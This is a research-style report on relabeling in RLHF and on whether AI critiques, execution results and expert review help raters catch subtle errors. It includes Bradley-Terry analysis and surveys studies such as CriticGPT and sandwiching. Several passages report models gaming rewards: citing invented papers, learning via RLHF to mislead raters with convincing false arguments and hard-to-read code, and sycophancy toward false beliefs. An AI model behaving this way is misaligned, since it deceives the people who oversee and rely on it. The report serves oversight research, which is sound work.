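# Relabeling with AI critiques, execution results and expert review: how far it helps raters catch subtle errors

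## What is relabeling, and why can new labels miss the same errors?

Relabeling means collecting new human judgments, or labels, on a language model's answers while the model is still in training. Developers need these judgments because a computer has no formula for scoring much of what they want from a model, such as a clear explanation or a fair summary. They pay raters to judge a limited number of answers, then train a second model on those judgments so that a person doesn't have to read every answer. The second model only imitates the raters and becomes less reliable as the first model changes, so developers use new labels to update it.

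New labels correct only the errors that raters notice. Suppose a model has started citing papers that do not exist. Its answers look well sourced, and a rater can discover the problem only by looking the papers up. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that such checking is expensive and that labeling operations leave it out. A rater who skipped the check in the first round will probably skip it in the second, in which case the new labels will favor invented papers as the old labels did. A kind of flawed answer that earns a high score because the flaw goes unnoticed is called an exploit.

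### From comparisons to a reward

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It starts with a model that has already learned to imitate good answers. The model writes two answers to each of many prompts (the questions or instructions a user might type), and a rater marks the better one. Developers use these marked pairs to train the reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. They then adjust the original model, now called the policy, so that the reward model gives its answers higher numbers.

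*RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) points out that reward modeling assumes a numerical score can express what a user wants and a network can approximate that score. Labels also cover only a small share of the possible answers, so the reward model has to generalize to answers unlike any in its training data.

To get from "better" and "worse" to numbers, developers generally use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison:

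$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, $r(x,y)$ is the score that the reward model gives to answer $y$, and $e$ is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. The left side is the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, which depends only on the gap between the two scores. If the gap is 0, raters are predicted to split evenly. If it is 1, 73% are predicted to choose the higher-scoring answer, and if it is 2, 88%. Training adjusts the scores so that the predicted probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

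The policy then trains to maximize its score minus a penalty for straying from its starting point:

$$r(x,y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the same probability for the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is needed because the reward model has learned only from the starting model's answers. Without some restraint, the policy moves toward answers that score well but that people do not prefer, a failure called overoptimization. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which optimizing harder against an imperfect reward model eventually lowered the policy's score under a stronger reward model.

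More labels of the same kind may not fix this. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes overoptimization to the growing difference between the answers the reward model was trained on and the answers the policy now writes. It concludes that standard RLHF may miss the best policy even with unlimited training data. These findings support labeling the policy's latest answers.

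### One relabeling cycle

A single round runs as follows.

1. The current policy writes two answers to each prompt in a new batch.
2. Raters compare the answers and record which they prefer. Developers can also send older answers back for a second judgment.
3. Developers combine the new comparisons with those from earlier rounds. They can pool everything, keep only the newest batch, or draw a fixed-size sample from all rounds.
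4. They retrain the reward model on the combined data.
5. Policy training continues against the new reward model, either from where the policy stood or from the original starting model.

Only step 2 adds new information about what counts as a good answer. If the raters miss a flaw there, the remaining steps carry the mistake forward.

### Errors that more labels remove, and errors they do not

Some rating errors are random, such as a misclick, a lapse of attention, or a guess between two close answers, and these can favor either answer. A systematic error pushes many raters in the same direction, as when most of them mistake a confident tone for knowledge. The two kinds have very different effects as labels accumulate, and we can calculate the difference exactly with the Bradley-Terry formula.

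Take one prompt with a sound answer and a flawed one, and let $p$ be the probability that a rater drawn from the pool prefers the flawed answer. Of $n$ raters, $k$ choose it. The formula fits these labels best when its predicted probability equals $k/n$, and solving for the gap gives $\ln\frac{k/n}{1-k/n}$. As $n$ grows, $k/n$ settles on $p$, so

$$r(x,y_{\text{flawed}}) - r(x,y_{\text{sound}}) \;\longrightarrow\; \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

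The value that the estimated gap approaches does not depend on the number of labels. If 70% of raters prefer the flawed answer, the gap tends to 0.85 in that answer's favor. The estimate will typically differ from 0.85 by about 0.22 with 100 labels and by about 0.02 with 10,000, so the extra labels only measure the raters' mistake more precisely.

Random flips do less harm. Suppose 90% of raters would choose the sound answer, but one label in five flips by accident. The recorded share falls to 74% and the gap shrinks from 2.20 to 1.05, but the sound answer stays ahead, as it would until half the labels flipped. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, randomly flipped labels in a public preference dataset and found that flipping 10% lowered reward model accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Between a sixth and a third of the labels had to be wrong before the average gap halved. In *Beyond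 Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model stayed competitive with its noise-free version after a quarter of its labels were randomly corrupted.

Which labels are wrong matters as much as how many. When Wu flipped the 30% of labels on pairs with the clearest difference in quality, most of the signal survived, but flipping the 30% with the smallest difference nearly destroyed it. Subtle errors are probably mostly in those close pairs, so the reassuring results from random flips are a poor guide to their effect.

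Hiring more raters does not help if they share the same weakness. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, work through an illustrative case in which 1,000 raters fall into groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 between the judgments within a group. Statistically they are worth about 48 independent raters. The average error stays exactly where it was, and agreement among raters gives no warning, since people who share a mistake agree about it. (The paper's own hypothesis, that stressful working conditions shift raters' preferences, is still untested.)

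Optimization then enlarges any gap the reward model has learned. If a policy maximizes the penalized reward perfectly, its odds of writing the flawed answer instead of the sound one grow by a factor of $e^{\text{gap}/\beta}$. With the gap of 0.85, the factor is 2.3 at $\beta = 1$ and about 4,800 at $\beta = 0.1$. At the lower $\beta$, the policy almost always writes the flawed answer, even though only seven in ten raters preferred it, and only mildly.

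A few comparisons in which raters see a flaw plainly can outweigh many in which they do not. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, studied pairs in which one answer agrees with a user's false belief and the other corrects it. With unlimited data and a reward model flexible enough to fit the raters' choices, the type of answer that earns the higher average reward depends on the average of $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ over all such pairs, where $p$ is the probability that raters prefer the flawed answer. Strong preferences weigh heavily in this average. If raters narrowly prefer the flawed answer in nine pairs ($p = 0.6$) and overwhelmingly reject it in the tenth ($p = 0.01$), the average is slightly below zero, so the correcting answers earn the higher average reward.

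### What repeated retraining has achieved

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the cycle four times in simulation. Their policy had 410 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, and their reward models had 70 or 160 million. In each round, they collected preferences on 1,000 instructions from AlpacaFarm, a public testbed for this kind of training. A reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied every label in place of people, and its score also served as the true measure of quality.

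Retraining helped a good deal. In the first round, the true score fell below zero when the policy was pushed far from its starting point, but by the fourth round it stayed positive when the policy was pushed just as far. Pooling all the comparisons worked better than keeping only the newest batch or taking a sample. Restarting the policy from the original model each round was also safer, because a policy that had badly overoptimized seldom recovered. The gains shrank after the third round, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth in every combination the researchers tried.

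These results are encouraging for relabeling with perfect labels. The model that judged the answers also set the ground truth, so any flaw it overlooked did not count as one. The study therefore could not have shown what happens when raters miss an error.

Even correct labels are not always enough. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterated RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) describes a small simulation in which an oracle supplied the feedback. The policy first moved toward the best answer and then drifted away, because each retraining used data from a policy that was already exploiting the reward model's mistakes. This happened mainly when the reward model was too small to represent the true preferences.

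A third experiment is closer to the case where raters miss a flaw. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built a policy whose better answers to certain prompts tended to contain the word "AI" and whose worse answers did not. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 ranked the answers. When the content was otherwise similar, it usually preferred the version without the word. Training still raised the share of answers containing the word from 19% to 100%, because a label records which answer was preferred but not why. A survey of human raters found the same pattern of preferences.

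Hahm and colleagues then relabeled and retrained for five rounds in all. The rise recurred in rounds two and three, slowed in round four, and largely stopped in round five, though the policy's answers also improved more slowly. By then nearly every new answer contained the word, so both answers in a typical pair had it and the comparison no longer rewarded it. The researchers planted this habit deliberately, and it remains unknown whether ordinary training produces such cases. But in any comparison, a preference label can count against a flaw only when one answer has it and the other does not.

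### What happens to real raters

The best direct evidence on human raters is two years old and comes from models far weaker than today's. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge answers from 7-billion-parameter models before and after RLHF. For question answering, 35 freelancers had three minutes to decide which of two options was right, given a long passage and the model's argument for one option. For programming, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests.

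The researchers tried two rewards for question answering. One was fitted to human judgments on that task, and the other to general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models. For programming, they had too few human judgments to fit a reward model. They observed that raters typically wrote two or three simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available.

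| Task and reward | Raters' error rate, before and after training | Wrong answers that raters approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Question answering, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the models were right, but it made their wrong answers harder to catch. On programming tasks, raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't checking less carefully. Arguments for wrong options were more consistent and used more convincing invented evidence. Wrong programs were harder to read and could pass every test a rater wrote, whereas the earlier model's wrong programs typically failed the first test. When the researchers instead rewarded models for actually being correct,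 those models misled raters far less often, which suggests that the original reward caused the problem.

Wen and colleagues did not relabel the responses. If they had, using the same raters and time limits, the raters would have marked about two in three of the wrong question-answering responses as correct, judging by the questions that both versions of the model got wrong. Those labels would have been worse than the ones the same raters would have given the model's responses before training. Raters with more time or skill might have done better, but the study did not vary either.

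Later work points the same way, though it measures the models more than the raters. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that training on feedback raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%, and on a marketplace test it also made empty rhetoric, unverified claims and other misleading language more frequent. Shapira and colleagues used public reward models to score answers that agreed with a user's false belief and answers that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts containing such a belief, agreement earned the higher average reward. Where the reward favored agreement, Best-of-N selection, which generates several answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, produced more agreement with the false belief as the number of candidates increased.

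If more labels cannot shift $p$, relabeling has to change what raters see or who rates. An AI critique is a list of claimed flaws, written by a second model, that the rater reads before choosing. Execution results show the rater what happened when a computer ran the code or checked the answer. Expert review sends selected answers to a specialist, who replaces the ordinary rater's label or makes the final decision on it.

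## How does an assisted relabeling round work, and how much could it add?

In an assisted relabeling round, raters see a critique or execution results before they label an answer. For example, if an answer cites a paper that does not exist, the critic (the model that writes the critique) might flag the citation as fabricated. The rater can then check that claim instead of searching the whole page for errors.

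*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a legal contract several thousand pages long. Even an expert lawyer would need a very long time to check all of it, but could quickly judge a few lines a critic picked out. Critiques help only if the critic finds flaws the rater would have missed and the rater can tell the critic's true claims from its false ones.

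### The steps of a round

The developer first chooses which answers to relabel. A random sample shows how common each kind of flaw is, but if most answers are sound, raters spend most of their time on sound answers. A model can narrow the choice. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a critic to find bugs in model-written code. They found that starting with the answers whose critiques scored highest for quality raised the chance of catching a problem and lowered the rate of invented problems.

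Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, used human judgments only where an AI fact-checker was unsure. They ran the fact-checker 50 times on each of 1,918 sentences. They accepted the majority verdict if more than 62% of the valid runs agreed, and used the raters' judgments for the other 280 sentences. With either method, raters are unlikely to see a flaw that the model confidently overlooks, so part of each batch should be chosen at random.

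Next the critic writes its critique, and the developer has to decide how many claims to allow. McAleese and colleagues found that longer critiques caught more bugs but also contained more invented bugs and quibbles. Their system searched through 28 samples for each answer and picked the critique with the highest total score, calculated by adding a bonus for each passage it commented on to a quality score. A larger bonus produced longer critiques, so the researchers could adjust the balance between catching bugs and avoiding false or trivial claims without retraining the critic. They did not know which balance would train the best policy, because finding out would have required a separate round of data collection and training for each setting.

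For code, a computer can run the program on a few examples and list each result beside the expected one. Developers need to check this evidence too. Farrag (2026) gave AI reviewers such results in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* A later check found discrepancies in the evidence for 389 of 1,036 programs, including missed examples and incorrect assessments. Farrag corrected the evidence and repeated the affected reviews.

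Raters can see all or part of this material. Jain and colleagues compared nine versions, most with different combinations of search results, quoted evidence, reasoning, a verdict and a confidence score. McAleese and colleagues put the critique into the rater's text box, where the rater could keep, edit or delete each claim and add others. Raters often kept claims unchanged or deleted them, and less often added their own.

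The developer can also ask raters for a first label before showing them the aid. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had participants answer a question and state how sure they were, then talk to an AI model and revise both. Giving a first label makes raters think before they read the critique, and Jain and colleagues cite research in which this step reduced over-reliance on AI advice. The first label also gives the developer a record of what the aid changed. However, the extra step takes time, and some raters may stick to a wrong first answer.

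Ideally, raters should record their reasons along with the final label, including which of the critic's claims they accepted or rejected and what they found themselves. Otherwise a label can be right for the wrong reason. A rater might reject the answer with the invented paper because it is too long, then accept a shorter answer with the same fault. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *FindTheFlaws* that research on supervising AI has mostly checked whether judges reach the right verdict, and far less often whether they identify the actual flaw.

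Some items then go to an expert, perhaps because the rater and the critic disagree about a serious flaw. Finally, the developer retrains the reward model. Its input still excludes the critique, so it has to learn to recognize the flaw from the prompt and answer alone. That may be impossible when an invented paper has a plausible title. The reward model might instead learn to lower the score of every answer that cites obscure work.

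### How much the labels improve

A simple model shows how the gains and losses add up. All the values in this table are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $s$ | Detection rate without help: the share of flawed answers whose flaw the rater notices | 0.30 |
| $r$ | Chance that the critic points out a flaw the rater would miss | 0.50 |
| $a$ | Chance that the rater accepts a true claim | 0.80 |
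| $l$ | Share of the rater's own finds lost because the critique narrows attention | 0.05 |
| $f$ | Share of sound answers that the rater wrongly rejects without help | 0.05 |
| $h$ | Share of sound answers on which the critic raises a false alarm, a claimed flaw that is not there | 0.30 |
| $b$ | Chance that the rater accepts a false alarm and rejects the answer | 0.20 |

With the critic's help, raters keep a share $1-l$ of their own finds. They also gain the flaws that they would have missed, provided that the critic points them out and they accept the claim. The assisted detection rate is therefore

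$$d = s(1-l) + (1-s)\,r\,a$$

which comes to 0.285 + 0.28 = 0.565. The share of sound answers that raters reject also grows, because some of the answers they would have accepted now come with a persuasive false alarm:

$$f_{\text{assisted}} = f + (1-f)\,h\,b$$

This comes to 0.05 + 0.057 = 0.107.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers are flawed, and raters reject a flawed answer only when they notice its flaw. The first two rows below compare the labels with and without the critic, and the other two each change one input.

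| Case | Flaws caught, of 200 | Sound answers rejected, of 800 | Correct labels, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 60 | 40 | 820 |
| Critic with the values above | 113 | 86 | 827 |
| Same critic, but $r = 0$ | 57 | 86 | 771 |
| Same critic, but $h = 0.059$ | 113 | 49 | 864 |

The critic nearly doubles the number of flaws caught but adds only seven correct labels. Sound answers outnumber flawed ones four to one, so a modest rise in the false-rejection rate cancels most of the gain. If only 100 of the 1,000 answers had flaws, the critic would lower the number of correct labels from 885 to 860. With these inputs, the critic raises the number of correct labels only when more than about 18% of answers are flawed.

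Counting correct labels gives equal weight to a missed flaw and a wrongly rejected sound answer, which may not suit a developer trying to remove an exploit. Without the critic, raters reject 30% of flawed answers and 5% of sound ones, a difference of 25 percentage points. With it, they reject 56.5% and 10.7%, a difference of 46 points. The assisted labels separate flawed from sound answers much more clearly, even though almost as many of them are wrong as without the critic.

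The false-alarm rate in the last row comes from Farrag, who tested six current models on short Python and Java programs. The models rejected 5.9% of correct programs when they had to give a verdict, an explanation and a fix, compared with 3.7% when they gave only a verdict. In a batch of 100 programs with 10 buggy ones, asking for the explanation and fix would lead the models to reject two more correct programs, but would also produce about nine fixes that pass the tests.

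These rates suggest that the invented 30% is too pessimistic for simple code. But the bugs were planted and the models caught nearly all of them, so we learn little about subtle errors from this test. The rate also depends heavily on the task and the model. Farrag cites a 2026 study by Mahmud in which twelve current models reviewed hardware designs and rejected from 2% to 59% of the correct ones.

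The value of $r$ must be measured on flaws that raters miss, because a critic's success rate on all flaws can be very misleading. Suppose two flaws are equally common, but 80% of raters notice the obvious one unaided and only 10% notice the obscure one. A critic that always points out the obvious flaw and never the obscure one catches half of all flaws. But the obvious flaw accounts for only 0.2/(0.2 + 0.9), or 18%, of the raters' misses, so $r$ is 0.18. Using 0.5 in the formula would overstate the critic's contribution almost threefold.

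If $r$ is zero, the critic misses every flaw that the rater misses, so raters gain nothing from it. They also miss a few flaws they would have caught unaided and still have to deal with the false alarms, which is why this case has the fewest correct labels in the table. The critic may still look useful, because it catches 30% of all flaws in the example if it points out everything that unaided raters notice.

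### When the reward changes direction

For a particular exploit, a small improvement in labels may not be enough. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that raters compare the exploit with a sound answer. They prefer the exploit 80% of the time when they miss its flaw and 10% of the time when they see it. If they see the flaw with probability $d$, the overall share who prefer the exploit is

$$p = 0.8(1-d) + 0.1d = 0.8 - 0.7d$$

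A reward model fitted to these choices with the Bradley-Terry formula scores the exploit higher whenever $p$ is above one half. The exploit scores lower only when $d$ exceeds 0.3/0.7, or about 43%.

The unassisted raters in the example notice 30% of flaws, so 59% of them prefer the exploit. With the critic, they notice 56.5% of flaws and 40% prefer the exploit. With perfect optimization and a penalty weight $\beta$ of 0.1, training on the unassisted labels multiplies the policy's odds of writing the exploit instead of the sound answer by 38, while training on the assisted labels divides those odds by 48.

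A weaker critic might raise detection from 30% to 40%. Raters would catch a third more flaws, but 52% of raters would still prefer the exploit. Training would still roughly double the policy's odds of writing the exploit, no matter how many more labels these raters supplied.

The better the exploit is hidden, the better the critic has to be. With $a$ and $l$ as before, if raters notice the exploit 30% of the time on their own, the critic must point out about 26% of the flaws they miss to reach the threshold. If they notice it only 5% of the time, the critic must point out about 50% of the flaws they miss.

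For other preferences, let $p_m$ be the share who prefer the exploit when they miss the flaw and $p_n$ the share who prefer it when they notice. If $p_m$ is above one half and $p_n$ below it, the threshold is

$$d^* = \frac{p_m - 0.5}{p_m - p_n}$$

If most raters still prefer an answer after noticing its flaw, helping more raters notice the flaw will not reverse the reward, even if all of them do. This could happen with flattery, if raters recognize it and like it anyway.

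Old labels raise the threshold further. If the developer pools labels from unassisted rounds, in which 59% preferred the exploit, with assisted labels, in which 40% did, the new labels must make up nearly half of the pool before the overall share preferring the exploit drops below 50%. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi got their best results from pooling, but every label in their simulation was correct by definition. When a round is meant to correct earlier labels, a developer may need to discard the old ones or give them less weight. The calculation also leaves out false alarms about the sound answer, which would push some raters back toward the exploit.

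### How to measure the rates

Researchers cannot measure the detection rate from ordinary relabeling data, because they don't know how many flaws the raters missed. They therefore plant flaws, called seeded errors, and count how many the raters find. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one as if they had caught it in a review. The contractors also checked that a critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, though the researchers did not strictly enforce this.

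That check made the bugs subtler, but it also means the critic's success on them may understate its success on ordinary bugs. McAleese and colleagues also used natural bugs that raters had already reported. These are more realistic, but they are a poor basis for estimating $r$ because each had already been found by a rater.

Seeded errors need an unassisted control group to show what raters would have found on their own. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, had raters look for flaws in summaries. For each question they used one summary by a model, one honest summary by a person and one that the same person had written to mislead. Each summary was judged with and without AI critiques. A different rater handled each of the six combinations, and nobody was given a text they already knew.

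The writers of the misleading summaries recorded the flaw they had planted and later checked which raters had found it. Raters who see many critiques may accept some invalid ones, so counting reported flaws alone could overstate detection. Raters found the planted flaw 27% of the time without critiques and 45% of the time with them. If the critiques didn't cause raters to miss flaws they would have found on their own, the formula gives $ra \approx 0.25$, compared with 0.4 in the invented example. The critic was a 2022 model, so the value today could be very different.

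Comparing two groups gives only the total effect. To separate $r$ from $a$, researchers also have to record or control what the critic pointed out. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, did both in an experiment with 29 developers, who wrote 72 reviews of programs containing 48 planted issues. They asked each developer to review three programs: one without help, one starting from a review by ChatGPT, and one starting from a supposedly automatic review that listed every planted issue. If a planted issue was missing from a developer's final review in the last condition, the developer had seen it and left it out.

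Developers who started from ChatGPT's review kept 89% of its issues on average. This figure mixes $a$ with $b$ because it covers every issue ChatGPT raised, true or false. Tufano and colleagues also found that developers given either kind of automatic review concentrated on the places it mentioned, whereas unaided reviews covered a wider variety of places. ChatGPT's reviews led developers to find more minor issues but did not increase the number of serious issues they found. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) still cites this result as a reason not to trust such reviews too much.

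Researchers can estimate $l$ by comparing how often assisted and unassisted raters find flaws that the critic did not mention. Suppose unassisted raters find 40% of these flaws and assisted raters find 30%, which is a quarter fewer. If flaws of this kind make up a fifth of all those that unassisted raters find, and assisted raters do just as well on the rest, $l$ is 0.05.

The control group should judge the same items as the assisted raters, in the same period. When McAleese and colleagues had assisted raters review answers that one rater had called flawless, they included only answers in which the critic had claimed a problem. A fair control group would judge those same answers without the critiques. Otherwise, part of the difference between the groups may come from which answers each group saw.

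Jain and colleagues split one pool of raters into ten separate groups, nine with different versions of assistance and one without any, as a new baseline. A new baseline was useful because unassisted accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.7% between the first and third waves of their experiment as raters gained practice. Quoted evidence helped in the second wave but made no significant difference in the third. In relabeling, the policy changes too, so rates from one round may not hold in the next.

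False alarms are harder to count than missed bugs, because someone has to establish that an answer is sound. Under the original scoring of Farrag's programs, the AI reviewers rejected 20.3% of the correct ones when asked for an explanation and a fix. After an audit and corrections to the labels, the rate was 5.9%. The released code for one of the benchmarks had defined its tests without running them, and Farrag later found defects in 79 programs that had passed the audit. When the reference label is wrong, a critic's correct objection counts as a false alarm. FindTheFlaws was built to provide a better reference. It contains long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban, in which experts have either confirmed the reasoning or marked the errors.

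### Sandwiching

Sandwiching is an experimental design that tests how closely people with AI help can match expert judgment. Ajeya Cotra proposed it in 2021, and *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reported an early experiment. The name refers to the AI model's ability at the task, which lies between that of the participants and that of the experts. The participants try to get reliable results from the model without help from the experts, who judge the outcome only at the end. If the results fall short, the researchers revise the method and try again.

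*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes measuring success by the gap between what non-experts and experts achieve when each group supervises the model. In relabeling, ordinary raters act as the non-experts, and the developer keeps the expert labels out of training so they can serve as an independent check.

Bowman and colleagues simplified the design by using known answers in place of the experts. Their participants answered multiple-choice questions with the help of a chat model. One set of questions came from specialized exams, and the other was about stories of about 5,000 words, which were too long to read within the five-minute limit.

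| Average accuracy | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Participants with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, from published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The model's help closed 55% of the gap between participants and experts on the exam questions and 63% on the story questions. These results are encouraging but cover only four people per task. The researchers excluded a fifth person from each task who did better alone than the model did, which broke an assumption of the study design. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which raters judging new answers cannot do. When participants' combined vote on an exam question reached the maximum possible confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

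In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed these data and found that participants did worse on exam questions after longer conversations with the model. They suggest that some of the gain came from participants answering the questions they knew and trusting the model on the rest. That strategy would stop working if the model knew everything the raters knew.

The researchers then ran their own experiment with 192 participants, using questions chosen to be hard for people without special training. Participants were about 55% accurate on their own and 71% accurate with the model's help, but the model alone scored 75%. If the researchers had compared assisted participants only with unassisted ones, the result would have looked like a clear success. Researchers therefore also need to compare assisted raters with the assistant alone, to see whether the raters' judgment adds anything.

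Even a well-run sandwiching experiment can only approximate the case where a model surpasses every available expert. Shah and colleagues call this the core difficulty of such studies. Researchers can hide information from the judges, as the five-minute limit did, but this doesn't weaken the judges' reasoning. A future model might also exceed the judges in reasoning or persuasiveness, which could make it much harder for them to tell its true claims from false ones.

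## Do AI critiques help raters find errors they would have missed?

AI critiques helped raters find errors they would have missed in the two experiments that tested this most directly. OpenAI researchers ran both, one on summaries in 2022 and one on code in 2024, with critics far weaker than today's. Later studies have mostly either given people older critics or tested newer critics without people, so how much a developer could expect to gain now is largely guesswork.

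### Summaries with a planted flaw

In the summary experiment described above, Saunders and colleagues found that critiques raised the detection rate for planted flaws from 27% to 45%. Each summary covered one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story, and raters had to write down every flaw they could think of. The researchers chose texts of roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words because they expected help to matter more on long ones. They set no time limit but told raters to read only as much of the text as they needed.

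Assisted raters also saw up to eight critiques. The critic generated eight, with varying amounts of randomness, and the researchers removed duplicates and sorted the rest by how helpful the critic predicted each would be. Raters could adopt a critique with one click and then reword it, but they reworded only 15.3% of those they adopted.

The people who wrote the misleading summaries tried to include severe errors that would take time to expose. Some summaries contradicted a detail buried in the text, and others left out something important that a reader could easily overlook. Each of the two detection rates has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 32 points.

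To check whether assisted raters were accepting bad critiques, the people who wrote the misleading summaries also judged whether each reported flaw was valid. They accepted 71% of the flaws from assisted raters and 73% of those from unassisted raters. But assisted raters reported more flaws overall, both valid and invalid. They reported 0.96 valid flaws per misleading summary, compared with 0.62 for unassisted raters, which implies about 0.39 invalid flaws compared with 0.23. If raters mark an answer down for every flaw they report, the invalid flaws also affect the label.

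Most of the extra flaws that assisted raters reported were minor, and most were omissions. Reports of major and critical flaws rose less. On summaries written by the model, assisted raters found a flaw 78% of the time, compared with 54% for unassisted raters, and gave an average rating of 4.9 out of 7, compared with 5.6. Nobody had planted flaws in those summaries, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop in ratings came from better detection and how much from stricter raters.

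In an earlier test, Saunders and colleagues varied the number of critiques.

| Critiques shown | Flaws reported per summary | Minutes per summary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 6.27 |
| 4 | 1.06 | 5.82 |
| 8 | 1.31 | 6.26 |

The first four critiques added 0.32 reported flaws per summary and the next four added 0.25, a difference well within the margin of error. A longer list might have helped further. But these counts include every flaw raters reported, valid or not, so later critiques may have contributed more of the invalid ones. Showing quotations to support each critique did not change the number of reported flaws. It saved raters a little under a minute, and highlighting words that the critique shared with the text saved almost as much.

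Two features of this experiment limit what it shows. The task was fairly easy, taking people up to about ten minutes, and Saunders and colleagues warn that the result might not hold on harder tasks. The critic had also learned by imitating critiques from the same pool of raters, so it was unlikely to write anything that none of them would have written. Much of its help probably came from pointing out things a more patient rater would have found. People's critiques were still clearly better than the critic's. A post on the Alignment Forum, *ai written critiques help humans notice flaws*, called the work probably the best published example of its kind in a realistic setting, but judged the assistance only "a little bit helpful".

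### Training a critic to find bugs

Two years later, McAleese and colleagues studied AI critiques of code. Their critic, CriticGPT, was a GPT-4-family model that wrote a list of comments, each attached to a passage quoted from the answer. Most of its training data came from bugs that raters had planted.

To plant a bug, a rater edited the code in ChatGPT's answer to a programming question. In one case, the rater replaced several separate empty lists with several references to a single list, so that changing one would change them all. Raters then described each bug and checked it against an existing critic, as explained above. The researchers replaced that critic twice during the project, so later bugs had to get past a stronger one.

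Planted bugs made the critiques easier to judge. When raters compared two critiques of an ordinary low-rated answer, they often disagreed about which was better, because nobody had established what was wrong with the code. They agreed more when they had a description of a known bug. Critics trained only on critiques of unedited code did much worse in the researchers' automated tests.

After planting a bug, the same rater compared three model-written critiques of the edited program with their own description of the bug. The rater scored all four from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether the critique caught the planted bug, whether it missed any other severe problem, and whether it contained a quibble or an invented problem. Raters tended to overrate their own descriptions, though they sometimes preferred a model's critique.

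The researchers trained a reward model to predict the raters' overall rankings, then trained the critic to score well under it. This is ordinary RLHF applied to critiques instead of answers, and it has the same weakness, which is that the critic learns to write what raters rate highly. The planted bug gives some protection, since the raters know of at least one real flaw that a good critique should mention. Training helped the critic catch considerably more planted bugs. McAleese and colleagues roughly estimated, by extrapolation, that an ordinary ChatGPT model would have needed about 30 times as much computing power in its initial training to catch as many.

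### Trading coverage against false alarms

Training alone produced a cautious critic. It made few false claims, but on bugs that nobody had planted it was less thorough than ordinary ChatGPT. The researchers compensated with a search procedure that ran each time the critic wrote a critique:

1. The program inserts the mark that opens a quotation, which forces the critic to pick a passage to criticize. The critic writes four different continuations.
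2. The reward model scores the four, and the program keeps the best two.
3. The program forces another quotation at the end of each, and the critic writes four continuations of both. The reward model again picks the best two of the eight.
4. After two more rounds like the third step, there are 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 critiques to choose from.

The program then adds the bonus for each quoted passage to the reward model's score and selects the critique with the highest total. Suppose a critique with two comments scores 1.0 and one with five comments scores 0.2. The short critique wins by 1.2 to 0.7 if the bonus is 0.1, but the long one wins by 2.7 to 2.0 if the bonus is 0.5. The four bonuses that McAleese and colleagues tried gave CriticGPT's critiques an average of two, three, four and five comments. Their main results use the bonus that gave an average of four.

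Later work at OpenAI offers a way to think about where to set the balance. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, described a code reviewer that OpenAI uses on its own software and offers to customers. They wrote that CriticGPT had been designed for simpler tasks and was unsuitable for practical deployment. For the new reviewer, they wanted comments that maximize

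$$P \times S - V - (1-P) \times F$$

where $P$ is the probability that the comment is correct, $S$ is the cost that a correct comment saves, $V$ is the cost of checking it and $F$ is the damage from a false alarm. The expression is positive when

$$P > \frac{V+F}{S+F}$$

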